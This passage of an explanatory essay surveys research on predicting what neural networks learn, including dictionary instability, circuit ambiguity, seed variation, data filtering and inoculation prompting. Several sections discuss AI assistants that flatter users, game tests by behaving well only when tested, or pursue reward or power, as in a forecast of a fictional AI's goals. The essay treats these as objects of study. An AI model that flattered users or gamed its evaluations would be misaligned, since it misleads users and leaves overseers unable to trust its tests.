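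A forecaster would also need a list of the skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that researchers can find quanta only after training, that these often don't match skills a person would recognise, and that the quanta model usually treats skills as independent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) addresses the last problem by letting specialised skills, such as debugging a particular kind of loop, depend on simpler ones. Suppose each level of specialisation has four times as many skills as the one before, and a network needs each of them an eighth as often. A skill's frequency then falls with its rank k roughly as k^(−1.5), because 8 = 4^1.5, so the power law comes from the way the skills branch. In synthetic tasks with such a structure, the measured exponents closely matched the predictions.

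Even a correct quanta model might not predict when a feature appears. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually build internal features while their performance stays poor, then suddenly solve the whole task. A forecaster who watched only the loss would think those features appeared later than they did.

The quanta model leads to a practical disagreement that experiments could settle. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeating the same text doesn't create new rare skills, so a larger network eventually needs more unique data. Liu and Gore think that once a dataset is good and varied enough, training on it for more steps may reduce the loss instead.

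### The last layer and the first

Some aggregate laws describe a network's internals directly. Neural collapse concerns networks that sort inputs into a fixed number of classes, C. By the end of training, the final hidden layer's activations for each class usually cluster tightly around their average. The C averages form a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle. Measured from their common centre, any two of them have a cosine of

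−1/(C − 1)

The angle between them is 120° with three classes and about 96° with ten. Theorists have shown that this arrangement minimises the usual classification loss when training also slightly penalises large weights.

A forecaster can therefore predict the geometry of the final layer from little more than the number of classes. But the prediction is the same whether the classes are cats, dogs and aeroplanes or three types of cloud. In a fully collapsed network, the average final-layer activation for cats is as far from the average for dogs as from the average for aeroplanes. We also can't tell from the prediction whether the network has learned what aeroplanes are or only detects shiny tubes.

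The neural feature ansatz describes the other end of the network. (An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer.) If W₁ is the table of first-layer weights and f is the function that the whole trained network computes, the ansatz is

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average over inputs of (∇f · ∇fᵀ)

The vector ∇f records how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose a network has three inputs and has learned the function 3x₁ + x₂. Then ∇f is always (3, 1, 0), and the average on the right is

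| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| x₂ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal entries predict that the sum of the squared first-layer weights from x₁ will be nine times the sum for x₂, and that the weights from x₃ will be zero. The other entries imply that every first-layer unit responds to the same combination of inputs, the one in the direction (3, 1, 0).

Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact, but report that it often predicts the strongest directions in the first-layer weights very well. Similar rules hold in deeper layers, and theorists can only partly explain why. The rule's main limitation as a forecast is that f is the function the trained network computes, so anyone using the rule before training would first have to predict that function.

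### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of features and circuits to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect to need all three and acknowledge that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer important questions about meaning. Meaningful distinctions are hard to express in mathematics. For example, nobody can write a formula that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, which is partly why people train networks to do it.

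Simon told Imbue, an AI company that funds the work, that explaining thought from quantum physics alone would be very difficult, but that explaining why neurons fire without atomic physics would be impossible. The programme's supporters therefore see it as a foundation for predicting concepts. For example, it could show when interpretability researchers are right to assume that features are directions, or explain how circuits form during training. Several supporters already work on such questions, including three of the paper's co-authors, Karkada, Kunin and Turnbull, whose theories of months, modular addition and in-context learning were discussed earlier.

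The case for predicting *only* aggregates is therefore narrower than the programme itself, and it is weakest where developers have to judge a model's motives or habits. A company could correctly predict its assistant's loss, and even its share of thumbs up, without learning whether the assistant wins approval by being right or by giving in to users. The assistant's 15% rate of agreeing with false claims is also an average, but measuring it requires definitions of "false claim" and "agreement" that a theory of weights and losses doesn't supply.

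### Whether the missing theory is about data

*Quick Paper Review*, a forum review of the learning mechanics paper, argues that the programme gives up too much. The reviewer thought it offered no hope of understanding the algorithm in any particular network, let alone of auditing one, and saw little practical benefit beyond rules such as maximal update parameterization. Days later, after reading more research on very wide networks, the reviewer partly retracted this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer now accepted that the field had made cumulative progress and predictions that experiments confirmed, but thought a theory of which particular features networks learn was still "far from established".

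Researchers have had great trouble explaining the most advanced language models with sophisticated theories of learning. A commenter on the first review took this as evidence that much of the relevant complexity lies in the data, and argued that researchers most need a theory of data. The reviewer replied that generalisation also depends on the network and the training procedure, since a rock learns nothing however good its data are, and asked why a theory of data would be more useful in practice than theories of learning had been.

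Simon and colleagues anticipated the objection and answered that researchers need both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. Results on small networks support this view. The circle of months comes from the statistics of text, but the choice between the clock and pizza algorithms depends partly on the architecture.

The commenter nevertheless identified a serious gap. People can see that writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to tell beforehand, from the loss functions alone, which two of these tasks are alike.

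## Is there one fact about which concepts a network has learned?

Researchers can check a forecast of a network's loss by measuring the loss. To check a forecast that the assistant will encode a user's displeasure, they first have to establish which features the trained network has, and they may disagree. Two teams using the same tool can list different features for one network or find different circuits in it. Better tools might settle these disagreements, or might show that there is no single right answer. The company could also train the assistant again from another seed and get a network that really is different, and better tools would not remove that difference.

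### Two dictionaries for one network

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few dictionary items, and its training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. Each dictionary item has one direction for detecting a feature and another for writing it back. For each kind of direction, they paired the items of two dictionaries so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They counted an item as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

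Dictionaries of about 33,000 items for the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their items, while dictionaries of 131,000 items for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the items in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched items were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its partner in another dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

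The language model was identical each time, so these differences lie entirely in the descriptions. They are also less chaotic than the percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the activations of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each item was to reappear in another dictionary. The average was about 0.75. Some 52% of items reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. (These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model was different and the test compared only the directions for writing.)

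Removing the stable items damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, far fewer items were stable, although many still received plausible explanations. The stable items therefore probably reflect something that GPT-2 learned in training.

An artificial example suggests where the unstable items come from. The researchers built activations from 100 known directions in a space of 32 dimensions and put 20 of the directions in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost every time, but items for the 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. A few directions are enough to describe every point in a plane, and many different sets of directions work equally well. In GPT-2, too, the unstable items fall in a region that recurs from one dictionary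 to the next. But that region takes up roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing it would help a forecaster fairly little.

### Whether dictionaries have a natural size

Researchers choose how many items a dictionary has, and the choice changes what the items mean. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six items can have one for each colour and one for each shape, and describes a blue square with two active items. A dictionary of nine can have an item for every combination, and describes the same square with one. Training rewards dictionaries for using few active items, so the larger dictionary will tend to learn "blue square" even if the network represents blue and square separately.

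Leask and colleagues found that small dictionaries for GPT-2 were incomplete. Adding certain items from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768 improved the smaller one's reconstructions, so it had missed something. One of these items, for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Items in larger dictionaries could often be broken into simpler parts. When the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the items of a dictionary of 49,152, it broke an item for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The breakdown was only partial, because the second dictionary accounted for about 55% of the variation among the items. Still, the researchers found no size at which a dictionary becomes a complete list of indivisible features.

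A small dictionary might have one item for displeased users, while a large one might have separate items for those who dispute a date and those who want a shorter answer. The forecast about the assistant could then look right with one dictionary and wrong with the other.

Choosing the dictionary that reconstructs the activations best won't settle which concepts a network has learned. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that, for the language model Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, yet only 2% of its items closely matched those in the other. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that such dictionaries will eventually agree as the data grow if, among other conditions, all the best possible dictionaries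 contain the same items, regardless of order. That condition is in doubt for language models.

Coarser descriptions of what a network has learned may be more stable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that broad clusters of related items may recur more consistently than the individual items.

### Tens of thousands of explanations

Circuits have a similar problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They deleted everything outside each circuit and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers.

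They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 such interpretations each, which gave 45,543 explanations of one tiny network in total.

One neuron can have two readings. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so that it outputs 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR, and if we set the threshold at 1.5, it computes AND. The activations alone don't determine which threshold to use.

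A causal test also failed to identify a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps. A match passed only if changing the neurons affected the output exactly as the corresponding change to the algorithm would. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

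Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Networks trained on more tasks may therefore have fewer rival explanations, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who studies language models. But nobody has shown that the number falls to one, and Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers alone of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

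These counts probably make the problem look harder than it is. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a test on them can't rule out much. Also, deleting the rest of a network shows what a circuit can do alone, which may differ from what it does in the intact network. But researchers have had the same trouble with a harder task, combining shuffles, and they dispute how networks do it.

Whether this matters depends on what an explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation need only let people predict and control the network. Physicists, for instance, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two circuit descriptions likewise agree about every input and every intervention, a forecaster has no practical reason to choose between them. The choice matters if they agree on the tests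 researchers have run but disagree about other cases, such as a displeased user who disputes a settled fact.

### Different networks from the same recipe

When two descriptions disagree about new inputs, researchers can test the network on those inputs, but the answer may hold only for that network. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

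The copies began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random start of their last layer and the order of their examples. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that some of them used syntax, while the rest relied on something like comparing the words in the two sentences. Later researchers found that these two groups lie in separate basins of the loss. The copies had therefore learned different distinctions, although the difference did not show in their ordinary test scores.

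Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models trained from scratch with five random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured how much the models' next-token probabilities differed between seeds throughout training. After a brief initial period, the models became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though each was getting better at prediction. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, while the smallest finished about as different from one another as they had started.

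The seeds agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare words they agreed less at the end of training than at the start. This is a problem for forecasting concepts, since a network presumably needs many of its finer distinctions to predict those words.

Other studies found more agreement. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers 50 runs in the same range of sizes, reports highly consistent training apart from a few outliers. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training configuration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020. The few phenomena with large gaps tended to have low accuracy, so the seed may matter most for those a model has only partly learned.

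An average can hide this kind of variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models from three seeds, with and without an initial stage of training on artificial data. Without that stage, the average score on a set of standard tasks stayed between 54.0 and 54.5 across seeds. But the stage's effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a forecaster could not have relied even on its direction.

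### Evidence that networks converge

Many researchers nevertheless think networks are becoming more alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as vision models and language models grow, they measure the distances between things in increasingly similar ways. The paper suggests that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal reality. If this is right, a forecaster could predict this shared representation and largely ignore the seed, and perhaps the architecture too.

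The evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why large models can look alike by chance. Many common measures give unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match will be higher even if the models have nothing in common.

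To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples so that, for instance, each picture was matched with the wrong text. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and found the threshold that shuffled examples exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold)

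with negative values set to zero. If the observed score is 0.40, the threshold 0.35 and the maximum 1, the corrected score is only 0.08.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with matching text. For a standard measure of overall geometry, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that compares only which ten examples lie nearest to each example, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance agreement on this measure is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are. As language models became more capable, their nearest neighbours matched those of vision models more closely, but their distances between examples did not. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

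*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) examines both global and local relations between examples, and also argues that structure converges rather than distances. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), four studies using different criteria have reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. These conclusions may be compatible, because models can represent the same examples as neighbours but place them at different distances. It is therefore safer to predict that a network will place February between January and March than to predict how far apart the months will be.

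### What examples leave open

Two networks could place exactly the same pictures near each other, and we still wouldn't know what either one represents. Either might be detecting aeroplanes or only the shiny tubes in Räz's example, because no set of examples determines which concept is represented. This point has roots in Quine's philosophy. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the same objection to the Platonic hypothesis and suggests that researchers would have to study how networks use their representations in tasks.

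A dictionary can't solve the problem by itself either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the activations, a method designed only to reconstruct those activations can't reliably separate them. For example, it couldn't reliably separate displeasure from the phrase "are you sure?" if neither ever appeared without the other.

Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses. If a probe and a method that generates images both indicate the same concept, we should be more confident that the network has learned it, though not certain. Räz also recommends using artificial datasets in which people have labelled the intermediate concepts, such as body parts in pictures of animals.

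Sometimes the methods disagree because they measure different things. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, gave an early version of Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet". Its output favoured "is" over "are". But when the researchers passed the same internal state through the output layer from the end of training, the result favoured "are". Simple probes could also distinguish singular from plural subjects before the model's output reflected the difference. A forecast that the early model would have the concept of a plural subject would therefore match its internal state but not its output.

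### What a forecast can be about

If only the descriptions vary, a forecaster can predict a quantity that stays the same whichever description researchers use. For example, the theory of deep linear networks already predicts how concepts lie relative to one another, but not which units respond to them. In *PhysSAE* (2026), dictionaries trained from different seeds on networks that solve physics equations agreed poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.35 between matched items. But the measured localisation of causal effects remained stable even when the researchers retrained the physics networks themselves. For the assistant, a forecaster could predict how much less often it would agree with false claims if researchers removed all linearly readable information about displeasure from a given layer, without having to decide whether displeasure is one dictionary item or twenty.

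Another option is to predict a class of descriptions and state which differences don't count. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for dictionaries. It calls a sparse autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs with unlimited data would give approximately the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of the items. The prediction "the network will add angles on a few circles" covers a broader class, because it allows any frequencies.

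How broad the class should be depends on what the forecast is for. The dictionaries of six and nine items carry the same information about coloured shapes, so someone who only wants to know what the network encodes can treat them as equivalent. Someone who plans to edit the network can't, because removing "blue" affects every blue object, while removing "blue square" affects only blue squares. The forecaster has to choose the class before training, because otherwise it could be widened afterwards to fit almost any result.

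If the networks themselves differ, the forecast should be a probability distribution over runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines networks that learn to add and are then tested on longer numbers than they trained on. At some sizes, the runs split into successes and failures. Suppose 30% of runs get 60% of the sums right and the others get none. The average is 18%, a score that no run achieves, so a forecaster should predict both the 30% chance of success and the accuracy of the successful runs. As the networks grow, the chance of success can rise gradually while the most common outcome jumps from failure to success.

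A forecaster might similarly say that in 80% of training runs, users' displeasure will sway the assistant only on uncertain facts, and in the other 20% it will sway the assistant on settled facts too. The company will probably train the assistant only once, and it can't learn from the forecast which kind of network it will get. But it would know to test the finished assistant with displeased users who dispute settled facts, and would know before training that it had a one-in-five chance of having to start again.

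## How coarse can a prediction be and still guide an alignment decision?

The one-in-five forecast would help the company plan, although it contains almost no information about the assistant's features or circuits. A far more detailed forecast would be useless if the company was going to do the same thing whatever the forecaster said. Decision theory provides a way to compare the two forecasts.

### What a forecast is worth

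The value of information is the most that a decision-maker should pay for a forecast before choosing what to do. It is the expected payoff from choosing with the forecast, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it:

value = Σ_f P(f) · max_a E(payoff of a | f) − max_a E(payoff of a)

Here f runs over the possible forecasts and a over the available actions. The value is never negative, because the company can ignore the forecast. It is zero if the same action is best after every possible forecast.

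Suppose training will produce an honest assistant, a flatterer or a test-gamer, which behaves well only in situations that look like tests. The company can release the assistant as planned, change the training data before release or abandon the project. The probabilities and payoffs below are invented.

| Action | Honest (60%) | Flatterer (30%) | Test-gamer (10%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
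| Release as planned | 10 | −5 | −100 | −5.5 |
| Change the data first | 6 | 6 | −20 | 3.4 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no forecast, the company should change the data, which has an expected payoff of 3.4. Suppose a forecaster can always tell whether the assistant will be honest, but can't tell a flatterer from a test-gamer. In the 60% of cases where the forecaster predicts honesty, the company releases the assistant and gets 10. In the rest, the assistant has a 75% chance of being a flatterer and a 25% chance of being a test-gamer. Changing the data would have an expected payoff of 0.75 · 6 − 0.25 · 20 = −0.5, so the company should abandon the project and get 0. The expected payoff with this forecast is 0.6 · 10 = 6.0.

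The same calculation works for other forecasts:

| What the forecaster can tell | What the company should do | Expected payoff | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer or not | Change the data either way | 3.4 | 0 |
| Test-gamer or not | Abandon if a test-gamer, otherwise change the data | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Honest or not | Release if honest, otherwise abandon | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| All three | Release if honest, change the data if a flatterer, abandon if a test-gamer | 7.8 | 4.4 |

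The first three forecasts each use two classes, yet one is worthless and another is worth 2.6, so a forecast's value depends on where the forecaster draws the line as well as on how many classes there are. Putting two outcomes in one class loses nothing if the same action is best for both. Here, a forecaster who can't separate honest assistants from flatterers leads the company to change the data for both. The unnecessary change loses 4 whenever the assistant would have been honest, or 2.4 on average, which is the difference between 7.8 and 5.4.

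The right classes also depend on what the company can do. If it couldn't change the data, it would release an honest assistant and abandon either of the other two kinds. Knowing only whether the assistant would be honest would then be just as useful as knowing which of the three kinds it would be.

Suppose the forecaster who predicts "honest or not" is right only 90% of the time, whichever kind of assistant training will produce. The forecaster answers "honest" 58% of the time, and 7% of those assistants are not honest. Releasing them is still the best choice and contributes 4.25 to the expected payoff. After the answer "not honest", changing the data is slightly better than abandoning the project, because some of these assistants are honest. That contributes 0.18, for a total of 4.43. The forecast is worth only 1.03, so errors in a tenth of cases remove 60% of its value. If the forecaster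 is right less than about 82% of the time, the forecast is worth nothing, because the company should change the data regardless of the answer.

Errors can also change which line is best. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time about "test-gamer or not" raises the expected payoff to 4.66, even though half the warnings are false alarms. That is better than the 4.43 from "honest or not", which was the more valuable question when the forecaster never erred. The machine-learning experts who tried to predict the side effects of Ye and colleagues' datasets were right 63% of the time. At that accuracy, either forecast in this example would be worthless.

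### The Reynolds number

Engineers have long relied on a coarse prediction about fluids. Slow water in a pipe flows in smooth layers, while fast water breaks up into eddies. It is extremely difficult to calculate the path of turbulent water, but an engineer can predict whether the flow will be turbulent from a single number:

Re = ρvD/μ

Here ρ is the fluid's density, v its speed, D the diameter of the pipe and μ the fluid's viscosity. Flow in a pipe is smooth when this Reynolds number is below about 2,300 and turbulent when it is above about 2,900. Water moving at 0.1 metres per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 2,000, so the flow is smooth. At twice the speed, the number is about 4,000 and the flow is turbulent. The eddies in turbulent flow use up energy and mix the fluid, so an engineer choosing a pump or designing a mixer needs to know whether the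 flow will be turbulent, but not where each eddy will go.

Simon and colleagues apply this comparison to the settings of a training run. Nobody can solve for the path of a large network's weights, but it helps to know roughly how training will change if the network is wider or the learning rate is higher. The coherence threshold in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks is a close analogue for concepts, since it is calculated from the data and separates the categories a network will learn from those it won't.

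Nobody has yet found a comparable number for alignment, one that can be computed before training and predicts whether the model will be an honest assistant or one that games its tests. Engineers learned their thresholds from experiments, and the thresholds depend on the shape of the flow. Along a flat plate, where the Reynolds number is calculated from distance along the plate instead of pipe diameter, turbulence usually begins at around 500,000. A threshold measured in small models might similarly be wrong for a large model with a different design.

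### Keeping a subject out of the training data

The coarse predictions that have most clearly guided training decisions are about knowledge. For example, a developer might predict that a language model will be ignorant of a subject missing from its pretraining data (the text it first learns from) but otherwise about as capable. This prediction doesn't specify any feature or circuit.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they had a language model extract key terms from biology papers. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

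Picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so to measure ignorance they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the strict filter reduced accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4%. Guessing would give 25%. On a harder version that prevented the model from comparing the options, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about chance. A general knowledge score fell only from 44.9% to 43.2%, or to 44.8% when a classifier checked the suspect documents in a final stage and restored the harmless ones.

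The decision was whether to publish a model's weights. Anyone can fine-tune a published model, and its developer can't recall the copies. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training did.

Developers have acted on predictions of this kind. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of a model whose weights it released, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed information about weapons of mass destruction from pretraining data. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random baseline, while preserving useful capabilities.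 The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes can improve some of its dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how much the filtering achieved, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

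A prediction can stay coarse while the filter based on it becomes finer. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to make models bad at medicine but not at biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, since a harmless document may contain a few medical sentences and models can learn from such scraps. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from quotations in English documents. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens did less damage to biology. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

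Filtering also became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. This trend is useful to a developer who can experiment only on small models, though 1.8 billion parameters is still small. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. Bringing a billion-parameter model up to an unfiltered model's level on medical papers then took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone.

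A similar prediction failed. O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching models false biology would make them more ignorant, so they had another language model rewrite the threat-related papers with errors. Fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the tests.

Filtering out toxic text has also worked less well. Models trained without it were sometimes easier to provoke into misbehaving, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or going along with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. Their explanation is speculative, but it fits Karkada and colleagues' finding that the months still formed a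 circle after the direct evidence was removed, because the seasons affect so many other words. If this explanation is right, "harmful text" is the wrong class for a forecaster to use, because it covers both knowledge that filtering removes and propensities that it doesn't. The company should not expect to stop its assistant from flattering users by deleting flattering passages from the pretraining data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering effective against some undesired capabilities, but warns of its cost, its errors and the damage it can do to a dataset's quality.

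### Describing the fault in the prompt

A developer who wants to prevent an unwanted propensity can instead use inoculation prompting, which means describing the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leaving the description out when the model is in use. For example, the company could put "Agree with whatever the user says" before each flattering answer in its training data. The model can then produce those answers by following the instruction, so training on them should have less effect on how it behaves without the instruction.

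*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests this on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. The researchers added a standing instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training examples. The trained models did not show the broad misalignment when given no standing instruction, or one to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The prediction here has only two classes, since the trait either appears by default or doesn't. That is enough for a developer deciding how to word the prompts for a useful but flawed dataset. But a model that doesn't show the trait by default may still have learned it. The instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and instructions about writing either insecure or secure code brought back some of it. The company could reasonably use inoculation if it wrote all the assistant's standing instructions itself. If customers could write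 their own, it would also need to predict how the assistant would behave under those.

### Sorting an AI's possible goals

The AI Futures Project used coarse classes to forecast an AI's goals, which are much harder to measure. Its scenario *AI 2027* includes Agent-3, a fictional AI that can do the work of human research engineers, and the writers had to decide what Agent-3 would want. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) divides the possibilities into six classes. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated, for every class, the chance that it would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's goals. The chances can add up to more than 100% because several classes can be prominent at once.

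| Class of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers wrote down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended, even where they wrote something else | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Being rewarded in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, or are useful for most purposes, such as power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
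| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Each column adds up to the number of classes that the forecaster expected to be prominent, which is 2.6 for Kokotajlo and 2.5 for the other two. They therefore roughly agreed on how mixed the goals would be, but disagreed about which classes would be prominent. For example, Kokotajlo thought reward-seeking was ten times as likely to be prominent as Larsen did. All three gave at least an 80% chance that Agent-3 would pursue different goals in different contexts.

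This forecast was used to decide what to write in the scenario, where Agent-3 ends up with a distorted version of its written goals and its successor ends up with goals that correlated with reward. A developer could use some of the classes too. If reward-seeking seems likely, a developer could plan a trap much like Redwood Research's honest test, which Kokotajlo expects would let a savvy team detect it. But the forecast put "something else" at between 50% and 90%, and a developer can't do much with that.

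Drawing the classes along other lines might also be more useful. A reply in the forum discussion *What goals will AIs have* notes that these classes mostly leave open whether an AI pursues outcomes or acts from something like virtues. A company deciding how much independence to give an AI might care more about that distinction than about where the AI's goals came from.

### What a broad class can hide

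The main objection to coarse forecasts is that most of the harm may come from rare situations that hardly affect an average. Imagine two assistants that agree with users' false claims 15% of the time in ordinary conversations. In one conversation in 10,000, the user has a false belief about a drug overdose. The first assistant agrees with 15% of these users and the second with 60%. Their overall rates are 15.00% and about 15.005%, so no practical test of the average would distinguish them. But if agreeing does 1 unit of harm in an ordinary conversation and 100,000 in one about an overdose, the second assistant does almost four times as much harm as the first. This objection applies especially to the aggregate laws that Simon and colleagues favour, which are meant to predict the average case accurately rather than give guarantees about the worst one.

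Two models in the same class can also respond differently to fine-tuning or to new information. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of harmful text. Both kinds scored about equally badly on direct questions about biological threats. After fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, the filtered models still scored as badly as before, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well, while the models with circuit breaking still did badly. A forecast that a model "will fail questions about biological threats" would have been right about both kinds but would not have revealed either weakness.

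Kokotajlo also suggests that an AI's goals may be stable only in a normal range of circumstances. Two friends with much the same values can disagree sharply about strange thought experiments in a philosophy course, and one student's answer may depend on a film they saw the day before. If AIs are like this, a forecaster could put an AI in the right class and still be unable to predict what it would do in a situation unlike any in its training.

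A forecaster can answer much of this objection by defining the classes according to whether a specific harm occurs. "Will the assistant agree with more than 1% of false claims about overdoses?" and "Will the model still be ignorant after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens?" each have only two possible answers. In the invented example, the test-gamer had only a 10% chance of appearing, but a reliable warning about it was worth 2.0. This approach works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, so it doesn't fully answer Kokotajlo's point about strange situations.

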